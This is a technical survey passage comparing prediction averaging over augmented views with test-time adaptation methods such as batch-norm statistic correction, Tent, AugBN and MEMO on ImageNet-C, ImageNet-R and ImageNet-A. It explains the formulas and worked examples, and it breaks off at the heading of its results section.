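# Averaging predictions over augmented copies versus adapting the model at test time, on corrupted and shifted images

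## Two ways to use an unlabeled test image, and the benchmarks that compare them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "lighthouse" or "strawberry". Engineers train the network on labeled pictures, and it does well on new pictures that resemble them. It makes many more mistakes when the new pictures differ from the training set, for example because the camera moved during the exposure, frost formed on the lens, or someone submitted a cartoon to a network trained on photographs. This mismatch is called distribution shift. ImageNet, the standard collection in this research, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. According to figures cited in *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), classifiers of the late 2010s got about 22% of ImageNet's usual test images wrong, and 64% once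 noise, blur, simulated weather and similar damage had been added.

The images a classifier receives in use rarely come with labels, but researchers have found two main ways to use them. Prediction averaging runs the unchanged model on several altered copies of an image and averages the resulting probabilities. Test-time adaptation changes the model before the final prediction, either its weights or the statistics that rescale its internal features. Some adaptation methods also use the averaged prediction to change the weights.

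### Why corrupted images cost accuracy

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) separates three kinds of distribution shift. The images can change (covariate shift), the frequencies of the classes can change (label shift), or the relation between image and label can change (concept shift). Noise and blur are covariate shift because they change the image but not its correct label. For example, a person can usually still recognize a lighthouse in a blurred photo.

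Image corruptions cause errors partly by changing the scale of the values inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where a pattern such as an edge occurs. Many of these networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract a mean from each feature map and divide by a standard deviation, so that the next layer receives numbers on a consistent scale. After training, these layers keep using the means and variances computed from the training images. Suppose a feature had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clean photographs, and fog lowers these to 1 and 0.5. The layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 1, so the next layer receives values centered on −1 with half their usual spread, and the error carries into later layers.

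Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed the network's stored batch normalization statistics on corrupted images and recovered a good part of the lost accuracy without changing any weights. They infer that the features the network relies on are still present in the corrupted images but badly scaled. The same correction did not help on a set of hard but undamaged photographs, which they attribute to the features the network had learned. Artwork also poses this second kind of problem, because classifiers rely heavily on natural texture, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, and an embroidered strawberry, for example, has the texture of thread.

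Better training helps, but networks trained on particular corruptions tend to memorize those and remain weak on others. Retraining may also not be feasible, as Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) note in *MEMO*, when it needs heavy computation or data that only the original developer has. That leaves the trained model and the unlabeled test images to work with.

Even without a label, a test image has a feature mean and variance that can replace or correct those stored during training. The image can also be edited in ways known to preserve the correct label, such as mirroring a photo of a lighthouse. If the model's prediction changes after such an edit, it must be wrong on at least one of the two copies.

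### Prediction averaging

Take an image $x$ and draw $B$ random alterations $a_1, \dots, a_B$. Each altered copy $a_i(x)$ is a view. A model with weights $\theta$ gives every view a probability for each class $y$, and the averaged prediction is

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_\theta\big(y \mid a_i(x)\big).$$

The prediction is the class with the largest averaged probability. Some papers call $\bar{p}$ the marginal distribution. The procedure needs $B$ runs of the model and no training.

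Much depends on how the views are made. The simplest method is to use random crops and horizontal flips. In the version that Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) audit in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, each crop keeps between 8% and 100% of the image's area and is then resized to 224 by 224 pixels. A small crop can miss the object entirely, while a flip only mirrors the image.

AugMix, the other common recipe, mostly keeps the framing and alters the picture instead. It builds three chains, each of one to three randomly drawn operations such as rotation, translation or posterizing (reducing the number of color levels), and applies each chain to the original. It then averages the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that sum to one. Finally, it blends this mixture with the original, using another random weight drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 by default. The blending keeps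 a view from drifting too far from the original, which would happen with a single long chain of operations.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix for training. They excluded changes of contrast, color, brightness and sharpness, and all noise and blur, so that a network trained with it would not see the standard test corruptions before testing. Zhang and colleagues then used AugMix to make augmented copies of test images. Because of these exclusions, it has no operation meant to undo a corruption. A blurred photograph is still blurred after rotation, so the averaged predictions all come from blurred images. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* that AugMix did not always beat plain random crops. CLIP classifies an image by turning it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing that with embeddings of the class names.

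A small example shows what the averaging does. Three views of one image give these probabilities for classes A, B and C:

| | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| View 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| View 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

A majority vote over the views gives A, by two to one, while averaging gives B. Class A leads by only 0.05 in each of the first two views, and B leads by 0.75 in the third. Averaging accounts for the size of these leads, which a vote discards.

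The last column holds the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log p(y).$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and with three classes it cannot exceed log 3, about 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For the averaged prediction, the three terms are about 0.37, 0.32 and 0.21, for a total of 0.90, while the mean entropy of the three views is 0.79. The entropy of an average is never below the average of the entropies, and the gap between them comes from disagreement among the views. For example, if one view puts all its probability on A and another puts all of it on B, each has zero entropy, but their average has 0.69 nats. The averaged prediction has low entropy only when the views are confident and agree, so several adaptation methods use its entropy as a training signal when there are no labels.

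A low-entropy prediction can still be wrong. View 3, the most confident of the three, could be the crop that shows the object clearly, or it could show something else in the scene. Averaging gives B even though two of the three views predict A, so it corrects the majority vote if the true class is B and introduces an error if the true class is A.

In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) averaged predictions over 30 flips, crops and scalings of each ordinary ImageNet photograph. Accuracy nearly always rose, but with ResNet-18, a small standard network, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed came out wrong. Cropping gives more weight to small or off-center objects, so a picture labeled "palace" can be classified as "dome", and zooming in hides the difference in size between a leatherback turtle and a terrapin.

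Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) reported the first test of averaging on corrupted images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They averaged the predictions of a ResNet-50, the field's usual baseline network, over ten views of each image (five crops and their mirror images). Accuracy on clean images improved, but accuracy on corrupted images rose no more than expected from that improvement. They therefore considered the method a computationally demanding way to improve accuracy, not a noticeable source of robustness.

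### Adapting the model

Adaptation methods differ in how much of the model they change. Batch-norm adaptation only replaces the stored means and variances, or mixes them with new ones, and leaves the learned weights unchanged. Tent also adjusts the normalization layers' scale and shift parameters, about 53,000 of the 25.6 million parameters in a ResNet-50, using gradient steps that lower the entropy of its predictions. MEMO changes all the weights in one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the averaged prediction, and then classifies the original image. With CLIP, some methods tune the text prompt that accompanies the class names, and others leave the model fixed but build up a memory of earlier test images.

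The methods also differ in how many images they need. Averaging and MEMO work on a single image. Tent and the usual form of batch-norm adaptation need a batch, because a mean and variance estimated from one image are unreliable. A single-point variant of batch-norm adaptation works with one image by giving most of the weight to the training statistics. This difference makes many published comparisons uneven. When Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet, batch-norm adaptation had 256 test images at a time and Tent had 64, while averaging and MEMO had one. A batch provides extra information, provided its images share the same kind of corruption, as they would if they came from a factory camera with a dirty lens but not if strangers uploaded them to a website.

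Adaptation methods also differ in whether they keep their changes to the model after a prediction. An episodic method restores the original model after each image or batch. An online method keeps the changes, so earlier updates can improve or harm later predictions. Its results therefore depend on the order of the images, while the order doesn't affect episodic results as long as the batches stay the same.

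| Method | What changes | Test images needed | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction averaging | Nothing | One | Not needed |
| Single-point batch-norm adaptation | Normalization means and variances | One | After each image |
| Batch-norm adaptation | Normalization means and variances | A batch or the whole test set | Usually after each batch |
| Tent | Normalization statistics, scales and shifts | A batch or a stream | Episodic or online |
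| MEMO | All weights | One | After each image |

Huang and colleagues object to sorting CLIP methods only into episodic and online ones, because a method can reset its prompt after every image and still keep a growing memory of past images. They instead sort methods by whether they update parameters, an external state such as that memory, or nothing.

Their last group contains methods that only combine the predictions for several views, and they count these as test-time adaptation. Huang and colleagues abbreviate test-time adaptation as "TTA", but Zhang and colleagues and Shanmugam and colleagues use "TTA" for test-time augmentation, which is prediction averaging. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) also uses it for augmentation. A claim that "TTA improves robustness" can therefore refer to a method that changes the model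 or to one that doesn't. Using the full names, prediction averaging and test-time adaptation, avoids this ambiguity.

### Four test sets

ImageNet-C measures how well a model handles damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, which makes 75 damaged versions of each. The corruptions are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather and daylight effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital distortions (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Most have an everyday cause. Gaussian noise, for example, appears in low light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. The rules forbid training on these images, but the benchmark includes four extra corruptions for tuning a method's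 settings.

Researchers usually test one corruption at one severity at a time. Schneider and colleagues, for example, drew each batch from images with the same corruption at the same severity. This suits batch methods well because every image in the batch is corrupted in the same way. Whether it resembles practice depends on the application, and a factory camera with a dirty lens is about the closest match.

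CIFAR-10-C corrupts the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 in the same way. These images are 32 pixels on a side and fall into ten classes. Wang and colleagues list 19 corruptions in the released files, made up of the 15 standard ones and the four extras. Most papers average over the 15, so a mean over all 19 is not comparable with theirs.

ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions instead of corrupted photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, origami, tattoos, toys and sculptures. Most came from Flickr. Paid annotators filtered the images, and graduate students checked the result. ImageNet's annotators were instructed to accept only photographs, so a network trained on ImageNet has seen few such pictures. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs from these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

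ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs, again from 200 classes, that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) selected for difficulty in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded many pictures and ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if any crop was classified correctly or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter. Another program then removed some of the images that repeated the same types of mistake, and people chose 80 of the rest by hand. Human accuracy on the finished set is about 90%.

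Because of this selection, a ResNet-50 starts with an accuracy of almost zero, so a method applied to it can hardly lower accuracy, and small gains deserve little weight. The filter also removed every image that a single good crop would have been enough to classify correctly, so for a ResNet-50 the set leaves out the easiest cases for averaging over crops. Both effects should be weaker for models whose mistakes differ more from those of the two filtering networks.

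Which set is hardest depends on the model. Huang and colleagues measured a mid-sized CLIP model without adaptation at 66.7% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, 74.0% on ImageNet-R, 47.9% on ImageNet-A and an average of 25.5% on ImageNet-C. The renditions in ImageNet-R greatly reduce a ResNet-50's accuracy but hurt CLIP very little, partly because the set covers only 200 classes, and CLIP does worst on the synthetic corruptions in ImageNet-C.

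### What a point of mCE is worth

Papers report results on CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A as ordinary error rates or accuracies. For ImageNet-C many use the mean corruption error, or mCE, which takes more care to read. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then, as a percentage,

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

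The denominator is the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same corruption. AlexNet therefore has an mCE of 100, although its error rate averages about 79% over the 15 corruptions. Lower scores are better, and a model that does worse than AlexNet can score above 100.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors to adjust for the fact that some corruptions hide the object more than others. As a result, a point of mCE is not a percentage point of accuracy, and the conversion between them varies with the corruption. AlexNet errs on 56.5% of brightness-altered images and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. If a method removes one percentage point of error on a corruption, the score for that corruption falls by 1.77 points for brightness and 1.08 for impulse noise. Removing one percentage point of error on all 15 corruptions lowers mCE by about 1.3 points.

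Measured results fit that rate. When Schneider and colleagues corrected the normalization statistics of a ResNet-50, its mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The mCE fell by 14.5 points but accuracy rose by only 11.5, so reading mCE points as accuracy points overstates most improvements by roughly a quarter.

A method can improve on one of the two scales and get worse on the other. For example, if it cuts the error on impulse noise by 1.2 percentage points, raises the error on brightness by 1 point, and changes nothing else, average accuracy gets slightly better and mCE gets slightly worse. Differences of a few tenths of a point on ImageNet-C can therefore depend on the choice of scale.

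## Batch methods on ImageNet-C: corrected normalization statistics and Tent

Batch-norm adaptation replaces two stored numbers per feature map, the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$. For a value $x$ in the map, a batch normalization layer computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad \text{output} = \gamma\hat{x}+\beta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch, over all its images and all positions in the map, and the layer keeps a running average of both. After training it uses this average for every image, corrupted or not, so a prediction no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

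In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the normalization statistics of one ResNet-50 layer across batches of clean and noisy images. Two clean batches of different pictures had nearly the same statistics, and so did two noisy ones. Clean and noisy batches differed more, even when they contained the same pictures. Benz and colleagues conclude that the statistics mostly reflect image style rather than content. A few unlabeled images of any subject can therefore provide the correction, as long as they have the same corruption.

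### Mixing old and new statistics

A mean estimated from a handful of images is unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues combine it with the stored one. Let $\mu_s, \sigma_s^2$ be the training statistics and $\mu_t, \sigma_t^2$ those measured on $n$ test images. The test statistics get the weight $w = n/(N+n)$, and the layer uses

$$\bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2.$$

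The setting $N$ is a number of pseudo-samples, so the training statistics count as much as $N$ test images would. With $N=0$ the layer does not use the training statistics, and as $N$ grows the model approaches the unadapted one.

In the previous section's example, the feature map has a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 1, but fog lowers the actual values to 1 and 0.25. For simplicity, we assume that the mean and variance measured on the test images match these foggy values exactly.

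| Setting | Weight on test statistics | Mean used | Variance used | Center of foggy values after the layer | Their spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| $n=1$, $N=16$ | 1/17 | 1.94 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.51 |
| $n=256$, $N=256$ | 1/2 | 1.50 | 0.625 | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| $N=0$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The next layer was trained on values centered on 0 with a spread of 1. One image with $N=16$ barely moves the channel toward that, but a ResNet-50 repeats the correction in about 53 layers, and mCE on ImageNet-C falls from 76.7 to 71.4. With $N=1$, the single image's statistics count for half, and mCE rises to 117.8, which is worse than AlexNet, because one picture's feature means depend heavily on what is in it. A batch of 256 images gives an mCE of about 61.3 with $N=256$, slightly better than the 62.5 with $N=1$.

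Schneider and colleagues also analyzed the trade-off mathematically. For the mean alone, treating each image as one independent draw, the expected squared error of $\bar\mu$ is

$$(1-w)^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2 + w^2\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ now stand for the true test values. The first term is the error from relying on outdated training statistics and the second is sampling noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives $N = \sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$. A shift as large as the fog example's calls for $N=0.25$, meaning almost no reliance on training, while $N=16$ suits a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. This optimum does not depend on $n$, but the measured one does: the best $N$ for a ResNet-50 was 16 with one test image, 32 with eight and 128 with 64. Errors in the mean can't be the whole explanation.

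### How many images it takes

With a suitable $N$, eight test images lower a ResNet-50's mCE to 65.0, and 32 images lower it to 62.2, the same as with the full set of 50,000. Without the training statistics, it takes about eight images to match the unadapted model, and results level off after 16 to 32 images.

Schneider and colleagues corrected the normalization statistics of 25 networks from a standard software library, using batches of 2,000 images, and all of them improved, often by around 10 points of mCE. Networks trained for robustness improved too. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix went from 65.3 to 51.0, nearly as large a drop as the ordinary ResNet-50's, so correcting the statistics fixes some errors that AugMix doesn't.

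Other groups reported similar results in 2020. Benz and colleagues reached an mCE of 64.9 with a ResNet-50 by estimating the statistics once from 32 random images of each corruption and severity. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, reported 60.28 for their ResNet-50 with statistics recomputed on every batch. Increasing the batch size beyond about 100 images added little. When they reused the first batch's statistics for all later images with the same corruption, performance dropped only marginally. The benefit therefore comes from measuring the corruption, which can be done on images other than those being classified.

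Schneider and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which normalizes each image by its own values and, unlike batch normalization, stores no statistics. It scored 72.4, better than the unadapted batch-norm network at 76.7 but far worse than the adapted one. They suspect that corruption also disturbs the features of networks without batch normalization, but that the disturbance is harder to correct because it doesn't show up in a stored mean and variance.

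### Large-scale pretraining removes the gain

The correction helps much less when the network was pretrained on a huge and varied collection of images. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101 32x8d, a larger relative of the ResNet. When the network was trained on ImageNet alone, the correction improved its mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. The same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images started at 51.7 and improved by only 0.1. A still larger version, 32x48d, got worse, going from 45.7 to 47.3.

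Nado and colleagues found that corrected statistics also lowered the accuracy of a network trained with the Noisy Student method, which uses 300 million additional images. They suspect that such a collection already contains many pictures resembling the corrupted ones, which would make the stored statistics a better guide than one small test batch. The amount of data may not be the only factor. A ResNet-152 from SimCLRv2, a method that learns features from unlabeled images before fine-tuning, also got slightly worse with corrected statistics, while the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50 improved by about four points.

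Many newer image models have no stored batch statistics to correct. Vision transformers usually contain layer normalization, which computes a fresh mean and variance for each image. According to *AcTTA* (2026), this makes them less sensitive to a shift in the mean of the whole test set. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) notes that methods that replace stored batch statistics do not directly extend to these models. The large gains reported in 2020 were for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-sized data.

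### Shifts that new statistics cannot repair

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, worked out which shifts the method can undo. It reverses a shift exactly if the shift multiplies the values in a feature map by a number $a$ and adds a number $b$, with the same $a$ and $b$ at every position in every image. Suppose all test pictures turn greener, and the network treats green as evidence for "frog". Realigning the mean makes only pictures greener than the new average count as froglike. Similarly, blur can weaken an edge detector's response in every picture, and rescaling the variance amplifies what remains.

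The method fails when different images need different corrections. The simplest case is a change in how often each class occurs. Burns and Steinhardt consider a single feature centered on −2 for class A and +2 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The classifier picks A for negative values and B for positive ones. If the classes are equally common, the overall mean is 0 and about 2% of each class falls on the wrong side. If seven-eighths of the test images belong to class A, the overall mean becomes −1.5, even though the features of each class haven't changed and the classifier works as well as before. Moving the mean back to 0 shifts class A's center from −2 to −0.5 and raises class A's error rate to about 31%.

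They reproduced the problem on CIFAR-10-C by keeping only some of the classes. When a single class remained, accuracy after the correction fell below 50%. Leaving the last 16 of the network's 37 normalization layers uncorrected prevented most of the drop in accuracy, while leaving the first layers uncorrected did not. Early layers respond to edges and colors, which occur in every class, and later ones respond to more class-specific features. For the same reason, Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test images so that each batch contains a mix of classes.

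*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) covers three collections of leaf photographs in which the diseases occur at very different rates. Recomputing the statistics made the classifiers worse, and the harm tended to grow with the difference in class frequencies (rank correlation 0.62). The harm was greatest for the ResNet-50, which had the most normalization layers. This fits Burns and Steinhardt's finding about deep layers, although the networks differ in more than depth.

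Different parts of an image can also need different corrections. Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the edges of each picture, leaving the central quarter of its area. The border lowers the mean of many feature maps without changing the values in the center. The correction raises the mean again, which distorts the part that shows the object. It reduced accuracy on bordered CIFAR-10 images from 65.0% to 52.5%, and on bordered images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, from 22.6% to 11.8%.

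When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all of ImageNet-C's corruptions and severities into one set, correcting the normalization statistics lowered a ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On the same kinds of images sorted by corruption and severity, the correction had lowered error by 11.5 points, so nearly all of the gain depended on that sorting. With batches of 500, Nado and colleagues still found an advantage when up to 19 corruptions occurred together, though their main measure there was calibration, how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) draws its evaluation batches from a shuffled mixture of image sources, which can make batch statistics counterproductive, and its main protocol forbids them.

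The results on uncorrupted test sets follow from the same account. ImageNet-R is the exception where the correction helped, because artworks differ from photographs in texture and color in ways that are partly shared. With more than 32 images per batch, the correction lowered a ResNet-50's error there from 63.8% to 59.9%. On ImageNet-A the error stayed above 99%. Nado and colleagues found that DenseNet-121's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 1.80% to 1.87%, though the network became less overconfident and its calibration error fell from 0.41 to 0.29.

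ImageNetV2 is a new set of ordinary photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. Models do worse on it, but its images share no change in appearance that could be corrected. When Nado and colleagues re-estimated the normalization statistics from test batches, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.3%. Schneider and colleagues found that the loss disappears with large batches, but Burns and Steinhardt still lost 2.3 points using the whole test set. They traced their loss to training. The network had learned from randomly altered images, so its stored statistics describe those images rather than plain photographs. Estimating the new statistics from test images altered in the same way raised accuracy to 63.8%, slightly above the unadapted model's 63.2%, but lowered it by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C.

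### Tent adds a gradient step

New statistics can recenter and rescale a feature, but they cannot make the network rely on it more or less than before. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, therefore also adjust the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of each normalization layer. For each batch, Tent proceeds as follows:

1. It discards the stored means and variances and runs the images through the network, measuring new statistics at each layer in turn.
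2. It outputs the predictions and computes their average entropy.
3. It calculates how a small change in each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ would affect that entropy.
4. It moves them a small step in the direction that lowers entropy, and leaves all other weights alone.

The predictions come before the update, so each step benefits only the following batches. A second run through the network would let the current batch benefit too, but would require more computation.

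Lowering entropy is risky because a model can always do it for a single image by becoming more certain of whatever class it already favors. Tent reduces this risk by applying one shared update to all images in the batch. In a classifier for two classes, A and B, let the score be $z = \gamma\hat{x}+\beta$, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ at the start. The probability of A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and lowering the entropy changes $z$ in proportion to $z\,p(1-p)$, so positive scores rise and negative ones fall. For three images with scores of 2, 1 and −0.5, the averaged update with a step size of 1 raises $\gamma$ by 0.225 and $\beta$ by 0.096. The first two scores rise to 2.55 and 1.32, while the third falls only slightly, to −0.52. If Tent had updated on the third image alone, its score would have dropped to −0.65. The third score falls less with the shared update because the two more confident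 images raise $\beta$, but this doesn't help if their predictions are wrong.

On ImageNet-C, with batches of 64, Tent reached an average error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new normalization statistics alone. An unadapted ResNet-50 has an error of about 61%, so the new statistics account for roughly two-thirds of the total gain. Their share is larger on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, where error fell from 40.8% to 17.3% with new statistics and to 14.3% with Tent. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports average gains over all severities of 12.17 points for new statistics and 13.29 for Tent. Comparing Tent with the unadapted model therefore mostly measures the effect of the new statistics, so Tent's gradient step has to be judged against new statistics alone.

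The two stages appear to do different things. Wang and colleagues compared the features of noisy images with those of the clean originals. Correcting the normalization statistics made the features more like the clean ones. Tent moved them away from the clean features, but closer to those of a network that had adapted with the true labels. The choice of parameters also mattered, since updating all the weights with the same entropy objective never improved on the unadapted model.

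Tent shares the weaknesses of the batch statistics it depends on. It did not improve accuracy on ImageNetV2, and on one difficult domain shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that when all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions occur together, larger batches help Tent, but even batches of 1,024 did not match the average accuracy of adapting to each corruption separately. Because Tent carries its updates forward, errors can accumulate over a long stream.

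### Statistics from altered copies of one image

Sometimes only one image is available, or the next one may come from a different camera. For this situation, *SITA* (Khurana, Paul and colleagues, 2021) requires the model to adapt to a single image, make a prediction, and then return to its original state. This rules out keeping a running average of statistics over earlier images. Schneider and colleagues found that such an average works almost as well as using the full test set, even if the images arrive one at a time. MixNorm, described in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), also depends on a running average, which it combines with statistics predicted for each image.

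Khurana and colleagues' own method, AugBN, uses altered copies of the test image, as prediction averaging does, but doesn't average their predictions. It runs the original and the copies through the network together and computes feature statistics over all of them, giving the original half the weight and dividing the other half among the copies. It then mixes these statistics with the training statistics, as in the formula above, and predicts from the original image. The copies are used only to make the estimated mean and variance less dependent on one picture. Because they are not independent images, two copies help less than two new photographs with the same corruption would.

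For classification, Khurana and colleagues used two views per image, each combining color distortion, rotation and several flips. They compared AugBN with averaging over the same kind of views, with Tent reset after each image, and with single-point batch-norm adaptation at $N=16$. The table below gives percent accuracy at the highest corruption severity for a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 on the other sets.

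| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 61.4 | 20.5 | 35.4 | 0.5 |
| Prediction averaging | 61.3 | 20.5 | 35.2 | 0.6 |
| Tent on single images | 55.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Single-point batch-norm adaptation | 65.1 | 24.5 | 38.4 | 0.9 |
| AugBN | 71.8 | 25.0 | 39.5 | 1.1 |
| AugBN with automatic weighting | 73.1 | 25.5 | 40.3 | 1.1 |

Tent's gradient step contributes little to its collapse, since replacing the stored statistics with those of a single image alone gives the same 0.3% on ImageNet-C. Both methods discard the training statistics completely, and in that setting about eight images were needed to match the unadapted model.

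The augmented views improved accuracy when AugBN used them to compute normalization statistics, but had no effect when the unchanged model averaged its predictions over them. This is a weak test of averaging, though, because it used only two heavily distorted views, which may have been badly chosen. It is also unclear how much the views help AugBN. On ImageNet-C, AugBN beats single-point adaptation by only half a point, so most of its gain comes from the image's own statistics. On CIFAR-10-C the lead is 6.7 points, but AugBN gave the training statistics a weight of 0.7, while single-point adaptation with $N=16$ gives them 0.94, so some of that lead may come from the weight rather than the views.

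No single weight suits every image, since a clean photograph needs no correction. The automatic version of AugBN tries eight weights for each image, keeps the three whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and takes a majority vote. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (2024) extends this idea to outlining structures in medical scans, using an ensemble of models that differ only in how they mix the training and test statistics. Like prediction averaging, both methods combine several predictions for one image, but they produce those predictions by changing the model's normalization instead of augmenting the image.

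## Averaging against MEMO on three ImageNet test sets

AugBN uses augmented copies of an image to estimate normalization statistics, while MEMO (marginal entropy minimization with one test point) uses them to compute a gradient. When Zhang and colleagues introduced MEMO, they compared it with averaging predictions over the same kind of copies. Averaging made results worse on ImageNet-C but better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. MEMO improved results on all three. Part of its lead over averaging comes from corrected normalization statistics and from predicting on the original image, neither of which requires a gradient step.

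### The algorithm

For each test image, MEMO proceeds as follows:

1. It draws $B$ random AugMix alterations and applies each one to the image, which gives $B$ views.
2. It runs the network on every view and averages the class probabilities.
3. It computes the entropy of this averaged prediction.
4. It takes one gradient step on all the network's weights in the direction that lowers the entropy.
5. It runs the changed network on the original, unaltered image and outputs the most probable class.
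6. It restores the old weights before the next image arrives.

Prediction averaging would stop after step 2 and answer from the averaged prediction, which MEMO uses only as a training signal.

For a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues used 64 views and plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00025. They chose these settings on ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions and kept them for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which have no images set aside for tuning. On ImageNet-R, four or eight views were enough for sizable gains. They also tried not adapting the model when the averaged prediction had less than half the maximum entropy (the maximum for 1,000 classes is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats), which did slightly worse on the tuning corruptions.

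Unlike Tent, MEMO updates all the weights, but it takes a single small step and then resets them. In preliminary tests without the reset, the model tended to give every image the same label.

### What lowering the entropy of the average does

MEMO minimizes $H(\bar p)$, the entropy of the prediction averaged over augmented copies. This entropy equals the mean entropy of the individual predictions plus their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much they disagree. MEMO's objective therefore penalizes confident predictions that differ across copies, which the mean entropy alone would not.

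The choice of objective can change which class a view moves toward. A classifier first computes a score for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities. Let $z_{jc}$ be the score that view $j$ gives class $c$, and $p_{jc}$ the resulting probability. Sukumar and Thayasiyam derive how strongly a step on $H(\bar p)$ pushes each score:

$$-\frac{\partial H(\bar p)}{\partial z_{jc}} = \frac{1}{B}\,p_{jc}\Big(\log \bar p_c - \sum_{c'} p_{jc'}\log \bar p_{c'}\Big).$$

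View 1 in the first section's three-view example gives A a probability of 0.50 and B 0.45, while the averaged prediction gives A 0.35 and B 0.57. The formula gives a push of +0.051 on view 1's score for B and −0.024 on its score for A, so MEMO's objective moves this view toward the class that leads in the average, whether or not that class is correct. Minimizing the mean of the views' entropies would instead favor A, with a push of +0.027 against +0.009 for B, because view 1 gives A the higher probability. The actual step changes weights that all the views share, so the scores may not move exactly as the formula indicates.

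According to the formula, if a view puts all its probability on one class, the gradient for each of its scores is zero. If one view is certain of A and another is certain of B, MEMO's objective is therefore high but has no gradient, so the step cannot resolve the conflict. Lower entropy also does not guarantee more agreement. Sukumar and Thayasiyam constructed a case with three views and four classes in which one step lowered the entropy of the average from 1.0714 to 1.0699 while the disagreement rose from 0.3709 to 0.3714. Agreement is certain only when the entropy reaches zero, and a single small step usually ends far from that.

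### Results on the three test sets

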